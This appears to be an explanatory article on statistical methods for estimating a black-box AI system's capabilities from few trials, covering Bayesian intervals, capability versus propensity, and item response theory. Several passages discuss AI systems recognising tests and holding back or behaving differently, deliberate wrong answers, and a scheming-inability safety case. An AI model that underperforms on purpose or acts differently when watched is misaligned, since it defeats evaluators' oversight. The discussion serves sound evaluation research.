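# Learning probabilistic models of a black-box AI system's capabilities from limited observed behaviour

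## Describing what an AI system can do from few observations

A capability model of an AI system is a compact description of what the system can do, under which conditions, and with what probability. An outside evaluator can give the system tasks and watch the results, but cannot inspect its program and can usually run only a few trials. Work on this problem draws on small-sample statistics, on educational testing, where examiners have long estimated a pupil's ability from a few dozen questions, and on AI planning, which studies how to choose sequences of actions.

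*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) opens with the question of how an elderly couple could find out what their household robot can do, what their commands would bring about, and under what conditions, as the robot learns and adapts to their home. A list of the robot's elementary movements would not help them, because whether it can clean the kitchen depends on how it sequences those movements. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) makes the same point about game-playing programs and their keystrokes, and adds that people new to an AI tool often do not know which questions to ask.

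Evaluators cannot test an AI system in every situation. Each real-world trial of a robot needs an operator and a fresh arrangement of the scene, and according to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), researchers commonly judge a robot's control program on fewer than 50 runs. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the LBM Team of the Toyota Research Institute (2025) ran each program 50 times per task and condition. The team still found real-world testing alone too expensive for meaningful statistics, so it also built a simulator. Software agents are cheaper to run, but good test tasks for them are scarce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning engineering tasks, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with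 fewer than three problems.

### The system, the probe and the model

A black-box system is an AI system whose inputs and outputs an evaluator can observe but whose internals are hidden. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the possible states of the environment, the aims a user can give the system, and an unknown rule that assigns to each starting state and aim a probability distribution over courses of events. The evaluator wants to learn about this rule, which is probabilistic because chance can enter through the environment or the system's own choices. The same command given in the same starting state may therefore lead to different results.

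The definition in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) also requires the system to stay fixed throughout the evaluation. If the couple's robot keeps learning from the household, it doesn't fully meet this condition, and last month's trials no longer describe it exactly.

A probe is an input or task that an evaluator gives the system to learn about it, and an observation is the recorded result. A judge, human or automatic, turns the system's behaviour into a mark such as pass or fail, and Wu and colleagues assume the evaluator sees only this mark. Judges make mistakes. When a second group of people at the Toyota Research Institute re-checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 robot runs, they disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of cases. This rate of disagreement is tolerable for a robot that succeeds half the time, but less so for one that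 should fail once in a hundred runs.

A capability model, unlike a list of results, covers tasks nobody has tried. Bramblett and colleagues illustrate this with a vacuum-cleaning robot. If the robot has the vacuum and is either charged or already at the charger, an order to clean a certain spot has three possible outcomes. Half the time the spot ends up clean and the battery flat, a quarter of the time the spot ends up clean and the robot is at its charger, and a quarter of the time the battery is flat and nothing has been cleaned. The description is compact because its condition involves only the vacuum, the charge and the charger. If ten other facts about the house can each be true or false, this one rule covers all 1,024 combinations. The probabilities matter just as much, because a user who knew only that the robot "can clean" would not expect a dead battery and a dirty floor one time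 in four.

### Prior, posterior and credible interval

The simplest capability model is a single number, the probability θ that the system succeeds at one kind of task. Suppose a robot tries to clear a table ten times and succeeds eight times. The obvious estimate of θ is 80%, but a robot with a true success rate of 60% or 90% could easily have produced the same record.

Bayesian statistics handles this by spreading probability over the possible values of θ. The prior is the spread before the trials. A uniform prior, also written Beta(1,1), treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After the trials, each value gains or loses weight according to how probable it makes the observed results. A robot with success rate θ produces any particular sequence of eight successes and two failures with probability θ⁸(1−θ)². This is about 0.0067 at θ = 0.8 and about 0.0010 at θ = 0.5, so the record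 favours 0.8 over 0.5 by nearly seven to one. It favours 0.8 over 0.3 by about two hundred to one.

Multiplying the prior by these weights, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the spread of probability after the trials. Here it is the curve 495·θ⁸(1−θ)², known as Beta(9,3). LSHTM's *Bayesian inference on proportions* derives the general rule that a Beta(a,b) prior with s successes in n trials becomes a Beta(a+s, b+n−s) posterior, with mean (a+s)/(a+b+n). For the robot the mean is 9/12, or 0.75, which is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds. This is below the observed 80% because the uniform prior has the same effect as two earlier trials, one success and one failure.

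A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. For Beta(9,3), cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a range of about 0.48 to 0.94. The same distribution gives roughly a 3% chance that the true rate is below one half and a 9% chance that it is above 0.9. The 95% in the more familiar confidence interval is how often the procedure would capture the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment, so it doesn't support probability statements about the true rate in a particular case.

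The textbook confidence interval is also unreliable on samples this small. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For eight successes in ten runs, this gives 0.55 to 1.05, although a success rate cannot exceed 1. For ten successes in ten runs, the interval shrinks to a single point at 1, even though ten runs leave some uncertainty. The Bayesian interval for the same result is about 0.72 to just under 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Bayesian interval or the older Wilson score interval, and both take a line or two of code.

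More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. Forty successes in fifty trials give an interval of about 0.67 to 0.89, and eighty in a hundred give about 0.71 to 0.87. An example in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two control programs on a pancake task. The first had 15 successes and 3 failures, and the second had 11 successes and 6 failures, so the two could still be equally good. With ten times as many trials in the same proportions, it would be clear that the first program is better.

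Critics of the method usually question the choice of prior, and their objection has merit when there are few trials. An evaluator who has watched similar robots fail most of the time might start from Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.2. The same eight successes in ten trials would then give Beta(10,10), with a mean of 0.5 and an interval of about 0.29 to 0.71. After eighty successes in a hundred, the mean would be 0.75 with this prior and 0.79 with the uniform prior, so the choice would hardly matter. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors, so that the error bars reflect the test results and not the tester's expectations. Broad priors are the safe default, but they discard what the evaluator knows about similar systems, which may be very useful when there are only ten trials.

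All of this assumes that the trials are independent and share one success rate. Ten questions about the same passage of text provide less evidence than ten questions about ten passages, since a system that misreads the passage may miss them all. Pooling different tasks can violate the assumption of a shared success rate. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot control programs, pools results from different tasks and notes that this treats them as interchangeable. Doing so is often harmless when estimating an overall average, but it can give a badly wrong description of what the robot can do.

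### Two systems with the same average

Suppose System A always succeeds on four of five equally common types of household task and never on the fifth, while System B succeeds 80% of the time on every type. Both average 80%. An evaluator who tried each type twice and kept only the total might well record eight successes out of ten for both systems, and so the same Beta(9,3) distribution.

Systems A and B should be used differently. The owner of System A can let it do four kinds of task unsupervised and should do the fifth by hand. The owner of System B can give it any of the tasks but has to check every result. Repetition helps only System B, because three independent attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 99.2%, while System A will fail at the fifth task however many times it tries. System A will never finish a job that needs each of the five tasks done once, in a single pass,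 while System B will finish it about 33% of the time.

The trials can often distinguish the two systems if the evaluator records the task type of each one. Suppose the evaluator initially considers A and B equally likely, then sees eight successes on the first four types and two failures on the fifth. System A was certain to produce that record, while System B would produce it with probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The posterior probability of System A is therefore above 99%. If the evaluator had recorded only the total of eight successes in ten trials, which System B reaches 30% of the time, the posterior probability of System A would be about 77%.

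Real systems show the same pattern in milder form. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong on 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The average also depended on who was in the test, since the same program would have scored much higher on light-skinned faces alone. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes reporting the average score alongside a measure of how even performance is across subject areas. That would warn readers not to rely on the average, but it would not show where the failures are.

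Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how often such differences change a comparison. They asked language models each benchmark question in several wordings with the same meaning, and estimated the probability A_q that a model succeeds on a random wording of question q. Averaging 1−(1−A_q)⁵ over the questions gives the chance that at least one of five wordings works, and averaging A_q⁵ gives the chance that all five do. With task types in place of questions, System A would score 80% on both measures, and System B about 99.97% and 33%. Among 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by at most two points, the two measures ranked the pair in opposite orders 53% of the time. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. But of two versions of Meta's Llama model with practically equal averages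 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one led by about ten points on one measure and trailed by about ten on the other.

The natural remedy is to estimate a separate success rate for each type of task, but this quickly requires too many trials. Two successes in two trials give a posterior of Beta(3,1), with an interval from 0.29 to 0.99, which leaves the success rate almost unknown. Wu and colleagues proved that no method avoids this problem in general. If m situations are unrelated, estimating the success rate in all of them to within an error ε takes a number of trials that grows at least in proportion to m/ε². They proved a stronger limit for claims such as "it adds any two numbers correctly". The errors may all lie in a small set of cases that the evaluator never tried, and testing from the outside cannot rule this out without some assumption that links the cases. A capability model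 is such an assumption, and using it to reduce the number of trials is justified only to the extent that it is true.

### Watching and probing

In passive observation, the evaluator uses existing records, such as logs of everyday use or results on tasks that someone else chose. In active probing, the evaluator instead chooses each task, often based on earlier results.

Passive records are easy to collect and reflect real use, but even a very long record may not show which of two models is correct. If the couple's robot always sets out from its charger, a year of logs will fit the rule "it cleans if it has the vacuum" exactly as well as "it cleans if it has the vacuum and a charged battery". A few trials with a flat battery, away from the charger, would separate the two. Verma and colleagues query the system for this reason, arguing that methods that only observe can produce a wrong model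 because they cannot create the situations in which that model would fail. On a related problem, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, 2025) had language models work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations from examples, and found that they did better when they could choose their own inputs and test edge cases.

When an evaluator chooses probes to find failures, the raw success rate no longer estimates success in ordinary use. An evaluator who used six of ten probes on System A's fifth task would record 40%. To correct for this, the evaluator can weight each result by its task type's share of ordinary use divided by its share of the probes. The fifth type makes up 20% of use and 60% of the probes, so its results get a weight of one third. The others make up 80% of use and 40% of the probes, so their results get a weight of two. Four successes with a weight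 of two, divided by ten probes, give System A's success rate in ordinary use, 80%.

### Three choices

Every method needs a form for the model, a way to choose probes, and a check on the predicted probabilities. The Beta example used the simplest form, a single success rate for all attempts. That form limits the choice of probes, because a single rate gives no reason to test one task rather than another, and so no reason to test the fifth task.

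Bramblett and colleagues made richer choices. Their form is a symbolic model, a set of rules like the one for the vacuum robot, built from statements that are true or false. For probes they look for sequences of tasks on which a cautious and a permissive reading of the evidence so far predict different outcomes. As a check they run the system afresh and measure the average gap between the outcome probabilities of the model and those of the real system. (Where a method predicts only success or failure, the usual check is calibration: of the tasks given a 70% chance, about 70% should succeed.)

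One test case was an agent, built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini, that moved around a small grid with locked doors and a key. It fetched the key 80% of the time when it started from the north-west corner, but failed when it started close to the key. A person writing a capability model from common sense would probably have assumed the opposite. An earlier version of the method used general rules, which give the same prediction for all parts of the grid that are connected in the same way. Those rules predicted the agent's behaviour poorly because it could pick up the key from some of these parts but not from others. The published method instead uses separate rules for particular places.

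## What a success or a failure shows about a capability

Someone who had seen the GPT-4.1-mini agent start only close to the key would say that it cannot fetch keys, while someone who had seen it start only from the north-west corner would say that it can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test result neither establishes nor disproves a capacity. How much a result shows depends on what "can" means.

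### Capability, performance, reliability and propensity

A capability is what a system can bring about when it tries, under stated conditions and with a stated probability of success. In symbols, the capability to do X under conditions B is P(success | a task of type X, conditions B, the system tries). The conditions include the wording of the request, the tools and the time allowed. For example, "the robot can clear a table" is incomplete without conditions and a probability, such as "in daylight, with fewer than ten dishes, nine times out of ten".

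Performance is what the system achieves in a given test. If the robot attempts the job on 60% of requests and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, its performance is 54%, although its capability is 90%. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use a similar distinction from cognitive science between performance and the competence behind it. A student may do well on an exam by cheating, or do badly because of panic despite knowing the material. The paper argues that researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without competence, but tend to forget that a competent model can perform badly.

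Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is capable of. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into four dimensions, including robustness (whether the system degrades gracefully when conditions change) and predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail). All four are independent of raw capability, so a more capable robot may still perform much worse when someone moves the furniture.

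A propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. One example is the robot's tendency to attempt only 60% of requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits as propensities.

### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give "when it tries" a meaning that applies to a machine by adapting an old philosophical account of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried.

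This definition fixes problems in three simpler ones. A single success doesn't establish a capability, because the model may have been lucky. A program that picks every word at random has some chance of producing any answer, but nobody would credit it with every capability. Requiring reliable success under one fixed set of conditions is too strict, because a poor prompt can hide a real capability. Requiring only that some set of conditions exists under which the model reliably succeeds would count coincidences as capabilities. For example, a model instructed to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right every time.

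Their full definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across tasks whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. "Trying" means only that this is the best explanation, and does not imply that the model has intentions.

An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding should answer 58, while the model told to say "57" will not. If "what is" becomes "what is the sum of", the answer should stay the same, but a model picking random numbers between 50 and 60 will usually give a different one. The answers don't have to be right, since a model that makes mistakes in addition is still trying to add.

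Harding and Sharadin then propose discarding the outputs that fail this test of trying and computing the success rate from the rest, under several sets of conditions. Evaluators could abuse the procedure by relabelling every inconvenient failure as a non-attempt, so Harding and Sharadin ask them to fix the test in advance. They also advise caution when few attempts remain.

The analysis has a known difficulty with systems that never try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The analysis still credits the model with the capability if it would succeed when it tried, although most people would say that training had removed it. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action that would lead to the result is practically available to the model. An evaluator can avoid the question of whether the model has the capability by reporting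 both how often it tries and how often it succeeds when it does. Harding and Sharadin think ordinary safety training mostly changes how often a model tries.

### Rare, fragile and memorised successes

Suppose a system succeeds in one trial out of twenty. With a uniform prior, the posterior for its success rate is Beta(2,20), with a mean of 9% and a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. If the trials were questions with four options, guessing would get about five right, so the one success is no evidence of the capability. If each trial required a long working program, guessing would almost never succeed, so even one success shows that the system can sometimes find the solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of success. A task is effectively impossible for the model below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and the model solves it reliably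 above the higher one. A task that the model solves one time in twenty would usually fall between them.

Whether to call this a capability depends on how valuable a success is and whether anyone can recognise it. If the true success rate is 5%, sixty attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. That rate is useful for finding a proof that a computer can check, but not for driving a car. For harmful capabilities, as Harding and Sharadin note, a single occurrence may be cause for concern. The reasons for the failures also matter. If fifteen of the nineteen were refusals, excluding them leaves one success in five attempts and raises the posterior mean to 29%.

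On the conditional analysis, a system that succeeds under only one wording has the capability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. The exception is a prompt that gives the answer away, since the model then only repeats the answer. A description of the capability should include the wording that works. If a system succeeds 95% of the time with one phrasing and 5% of the time with each of nine others, a user who knows the right phrasing gets a 95% success rate, while a user who picks one of the ten at random gets 14%.

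Searching for the best wording also tends to overstate how well the system does with that wording. Suppose a system succeeds 30% of the time under every wording, and an evaluator tries twenty wordings on five questions each. The chance that at least one wording scores four or five out of five is about 46%. The evaluator has to test the best-scoring wording again on fresh questions before trusting its score.

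Memorised answers are the hardest case to detect from results alone. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its high score was weak evidence of causal reasoning. They also cite work finding that BERT, an early language model, judged well whether one sentence follows from another but relied largely on shortcuts such as shared words, and did worse on examples built to defeat them. In both cases, evaluators can use new questions on which the suspected trick gives the wrong answer.

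Whether memorisation rules out a capability depends on the range of inputs the claim covers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a giant table of stored sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle new cases. But there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit numbers. A system that had stored them all would get every sum in that range right, and Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who has memorised every case does have the ability. The table would not support a claim about three-digit numbers. A capability model should therefore state its range and draw some of its probes from near the edge of that range.

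### From failed probes to a missing capability

The conditional analysis makes failures harder to interpret than successes. One suitable set of conditions is enough to show that a system can do X, whereas to show that it cannot, the evaluator has to rule out every set. The inference from failure to incapacity runs as follows:

1. The system failed these probes.
2. The probes required capability X and no other capability that the system lacks.
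3. The system tried.
4. The prompt, the tools and the computing budget brought out its best.
5. The grader marked the results correctly.
6. So the system lacks X, or has it only at a low rate of success.

The conclusion is about a rate because even perfect probes cannot rule out rare success. With a uniform prior, if a system has no successes in twenty trials, there is a 95% probability that its true success rate is below 13%. If it has none in a hundred trials, the bound is about 3%.

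Probes often demand more than the capability they are meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Hu and Frank of whether language models track English grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gave worse results than checking whether it assigned a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it. In a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side took this as evidence that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy, and the other replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did badly. An evaluator who sees only answers can respond with a control probe that requires the counting and no analogy. If the system passes the control and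 still fails the full task, the excuse is much weaker. (Rating every task for each capability it demands extends this idea to many capabilities at once.)

A system may also fail because it did not try. Refusals are easy to spot, and the evaluator can check for less obvious cases with the input changes described above, or with harmless tasks that make the same demands. Neither check is conclusive. For example, a system that deliberately added one to every correct sum would respond to changes in the numbers and ignore changes in phrasing, so it would appear to be trying but bad at addition. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone cannot always show what a system was trying to do, and that finding out may require looking inside the model, which an outside evaluator cannot do.

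The objection about prompts, tools and budgets has the most evidence. A model that fails a task can succeed at it when allowed to write out intermediate steps or given a few worked examples. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal computation before it answers. It was asked what was too big when someone put glow sticks into jars and had to buy larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Evaluators can respond to the objection by searching over prompts, tools and budgets, reporting how wide the search was, and limiting their conclusion to it. For example, evidence can support the claim that a system had no success with any of thirty prompts and up to an hour of computing.

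A grading error can also look like a missing capability. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding after an update because of a superficial change in how it formatted its code. Regrading a sample of the failures by hand would have caught this error, and it usually takes less work than running new probes.

A 2025 dispute shows how these premises interact. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing complexity. Beyond a certain complexity, their accuracy collapsed. As they approached that point, they also wrote less working, although most were well below their output limit, and the paper took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the collapse to the length of the answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving N discs takes 2^N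 − 1 moves, so nine discs take 511. The models could write a short program that generates the moves, and the comment took this as proof that they understood the method.

The comment also acknowledged that most models collapsed well before they reached the output limit, so that limit can't fully explain the failures. The short program isn't decisive either, because a model might have memorised the solution to a textbook puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then split the puzzles into smaller pieces and concluded that output limits did not account for all of the weakness. Together, the results show that these models could not reliably carry out long solutions under the conditions tested, but not that they lacked the method or would have failed with a different set-up.

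Repeated failures on the same kind of probe cannot distinguish a missing capability from a flaw in the probes. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a system lacks a capability or has it with an 80% success rate, and sees a 10% chance that some flaw, such as a missing tool, makes every probe fail. After five failures, the probability that the system has the capability is 9.1%. After fifty it is still 9.1%, because the flaw would make every probe fail regardless of how many were run. If a second batch under a different set-up, with its own independent 10% chance of a flaw, also failed, the probability would fall to about 1%.

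Google DeepMind relied on this inference when it argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, partly because the model did badly on tests of the abilities this would take. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the objections of six outside reviewers. They could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. They wanted to know how much more probable the failures would be if the claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison that turns a prior into a posterior. They also pointed out that developers work to improve some of these abilities to make their products more useful, so a finding of inability needs an expiry date.

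### Propensities and the two-sided curve

In the usual statistical model of ability, which the next section explains, the probability of success rises steadily with the system's ability. Propensities don't work like this, because too much of one can be as harmful as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

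They place a system's propensity θ on a scale, here running from risk-seeking (negative) to risk-averse (positive), and give each task an interval from L to U within which a system will probably succeed. The probability of success is the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The rising curve lowers the probability of success when the system has too little of the propensity, and the falling curve lowers it when the system has too much. The parameter a sets how sharply the probability drops at the edges of the interval. In this form, with A equal to 1, the formula would give narrow intervals a low peak, even though a task that tolerates little bias can still be easy for an unbiased system. The final formula therefore replaces a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the interval's width, and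 sets A to 1/σ(a′r)². This makes the peak exactly 1 and keeps the probability at either edge close to one half.

For the gamble, the interval runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a system at the midpoint, −1, is certain to succeed. The probability of success falls to 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at the upper edge, 0.17 at 2, and 0.04 at 3. To estimate an unknown θ, the evaluator records successes and failures on many tasks with known intervals and finds the value that makes the record most probable.

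The ordinary ability model is the special case in which no level of ability is too high for the task. U then goes to infinity, and the falling curve becomes 1 everywhere. The corrections also disappear, because 1/r goes to zero, a′ returns to a, and A becomes 1. This leaves the standard curve, σ(a(θ − L)), with L as the task's difficulty.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on twelve language models and four propensities: favouring red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They instructed each model to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured θ tracked the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. One model, Nemo, hardly responded to instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12.

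In a harder test, the researchers examined whether propensities help to predict success on other tasks. They trained predictors on ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then added ratings of its propensity intervals. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text supplied, adding the interval for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69 or 0.70. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark excluded from its training, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. When the training included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

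These improvements are small, and the 360 questions were chosen to bring out one of the propensities. On question-and-answer tests, capabilities seem to account for most of the predictable variation. The authors expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they have not yet tested this.

Romero, Li and colleagues released 8,376 questions covering 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026). A language model wrote each question for a particular interval of levels, and a second model estimated the interval without seeing the first model's label. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of questions and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%. These figures measure how consistently two models apply the same definitions. There is no independent record of the correct intervals, so the battery's value will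 depend on how well it predicts behaviour.

### Tests that the system recognises

All these estimates assume that a system's behaviour in a test is representative of its behaviour afterwards. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows that recent language models can often tell when they are being tested. They may still behave as they would outside a test, but this now needs evidence.

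If a system can recognise when it is being tested, its success on a capability probe is still mostly reliable evidence, because it cannot produce a correct new proof that is beyond its ability, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The exception is a system that cheats by exploiting its knowledge of the test. A failure becomes weaker evidence, since the system may have held back. Evidence about propensities is weakened most, because the system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

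Suppose an evaluator sees no misconduct in a hundred trials and concludes that the rate is probably below 3%. If the system recognised eighty of the trials as tests, and it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other twenty are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 13%. The evaluator usually doesn't know which trials the system didn't recognise as tests, or whether there were any.

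## Ability and difficulty on one scale

Estimating a separate success rate for each type of task takes too many trials, because a result on one type provides no information about the others. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, links the tasks by placing test-takers' ability and question difficulty on a single scale. A success on a hard question then raises the predicted chance of success on every other question, so a few answers can support predictions about hundreds of others.

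### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a system of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b).

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the propensity formula, and θ is a position on the scale, not a success rate. A system whose ability θ equals an item's difficulty b has an even chance of success. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. Zero is usually set at the average ability of the source systems, the earlier systems whose recorded results help to interpret a new one. The model also assumes that, for a system of given ability, success on one item doesn't change the chance of success on another.

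A few answers from a new system are not enough to estimate both its ability and the difficulty of the items, so the evaluator estimates the difficulties from the source systems' scores. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) uses the formula b = log((1 − p)/p), where p is the source systems' average score on the item. An item that 73% of them get right has a difficulty of −1, and one that 27% get right has a difficulty of 1. The formula is an approximation when the source systems differ in ability. If their abilities follow a standard normal distribution, it gives about 1.7 for an item with a true difficulty of 2.

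The evaluator then treats the difficulties as known and estimates only θ for the new system. This saves many trials, but any error in the difficulties carries over into the estimate of θ.

### Three answers and a fourth item

Suppose a new system answers three items, getting those of difficulty −1 and 0 right and the one of difficulty 1 wrong. The prior for its ability is a standard normal distribution, which is reasonable if the system resembles the source systems. A coarse grid of five possible abilities is enough to show the calculation.

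| Ability θ | Prior | Probability of right, right, wrong | Posterior | Chance on an item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 0.244 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.403 | 0.267 | 0.470 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.343 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.226 | 0.054 | 0.500 |

For an ability of 1, the probability of the three results is σ(2) × σ(1) × (1 − σ(0)) = 0.881 × 0.731 × 0.5, or 0.322. Multiplying the probability at each ability by the prior and rescaling, as before, gives the posterior. Its mean is 0.31, and on a finer grid its 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.9. After three answers, this interval is only slightly narrower than the prior's, which runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

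To predict the fourth item, the evaluator averages the last column, weighted by the posterior, which gives 18%. Using only the mean ability, 0.31, would give 16%. The average is higher because it includes the chance that the system is much better than its mean estimate.

In the Rasch model, the posterior depends only on how many items the system got right, not on which ones. A system that failed the easiest item and passed the two harder ones would get the same posterior and the same 18%. At any ability, though, that pattern is 7.4 times less probable under the model than the one in the table, so an evaluator who keeps the individual answers can notice that it is unusual.

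### Discrimination and several abilities

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a to each item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A system whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if a = 2 and a 62% chance if a = 0.5. Correct answers no longer count equally, because each is weighted by its item's discrimination. If the failed item in the example had a discrimination of 0.2, the failure would matter less and the posterior mean would rise from 0.31 to 0.49.

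*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted this model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Many of the items with low discrimination were mislabelled. Stronger models have little advantage on a question whose official answer is wrong, so it makes sense for such items to count for less.

Some systems are good at one kind of item and bad at another, which a single θ cannot represent. The multidimensional model gives each system a list of abilities and each item a matching list of discriminations. With two abilities,

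P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b).

An item that needs only the first ability has a₂ = 0. When an item needs both, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other in the model. If the item's two discriminations are equal, a robot with a planning ability of 2 and a gripping ability of −2 gets the same prediction as a robot with 0 for both. That is implausible for a task like carrying a glass, because a robot that cannot hold the glass will fail however well it plans.

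### Rebuilding a full benchmark score

Often the evaluator wants the score that a system would have had on the whole benchmark. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied this for a data-analysis agent at Meta, whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. They estimate the agent's ability from the questions it has answered and replace each missing result with its predicted probability of success:

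rebuilt score = (correct answers + sum of predicted probabilities for the unseen items) / N.

Suppose the three items in the example belong to a ten-item benchmark. The other seven items are harder, three with difficulty 1 and four with difficulty 2. At an ability of 0.31, the system has a 33% chance of answering each difficulty-1 item correctly and a 16% chance for each difficulty-2 item. Including the 2 observed items it got right, its expected total is 2 + 1.00 + 0.62, or about 3.6 out of ten, so the rebuilt score is 36%. The raw score on the observed items, 67%, would be far too high an estimate for the whole benchmark.

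Another estimate uses only the observed answers but weights each by the share of the benchmark that it represents. The items of difficulty −1 and 0 represent only themselves, so each has a weight of 0.1. The failed item of difficulty 1 also represents the seven unseen items, so it has a weight of 0.8. The weighted average is 20%. It doesn't depend on the formula for P(correct), but a lucky answer on the item of difficulty 1 would have raised it to 100%.

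She and Lin blend the two estimates, giving the weighted average a share λ and the rebuilt score the rest:

λ = B² / (V/(4n) + B²).

Here n is the number of observed answers, V is the typical variance of single results within a run, and B is the typical error of rebuilt scores on past runs. The 4 is a convention that halves the assumed sampling error. The rule gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller expected squared error. If V is 0.24 and B is five percentage points, three answers give λ = 0.11 and a blended score of 34%. With 300 answers from a larger benchmark, λ would be 0.93, because the sampling error of the direct average would be much smaller than the model's error.

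Blending made little difference in She and Lin's best set-up, which spread the chosen questions evenly over the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.43 points for the weighted average and 1.40 for the blend. Blending cut the error from 7.95 to 5.47 points when they chose 50 questions by grouping those with similar parameters, but raised it from 6.2 to 10.1 when they chose ten by grouping those with similar past results. They had measured B with half of each run's results revealed, which probably makes the rebuilt score look more accurate than it is with ten answers.

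### Human time in place of difficulty

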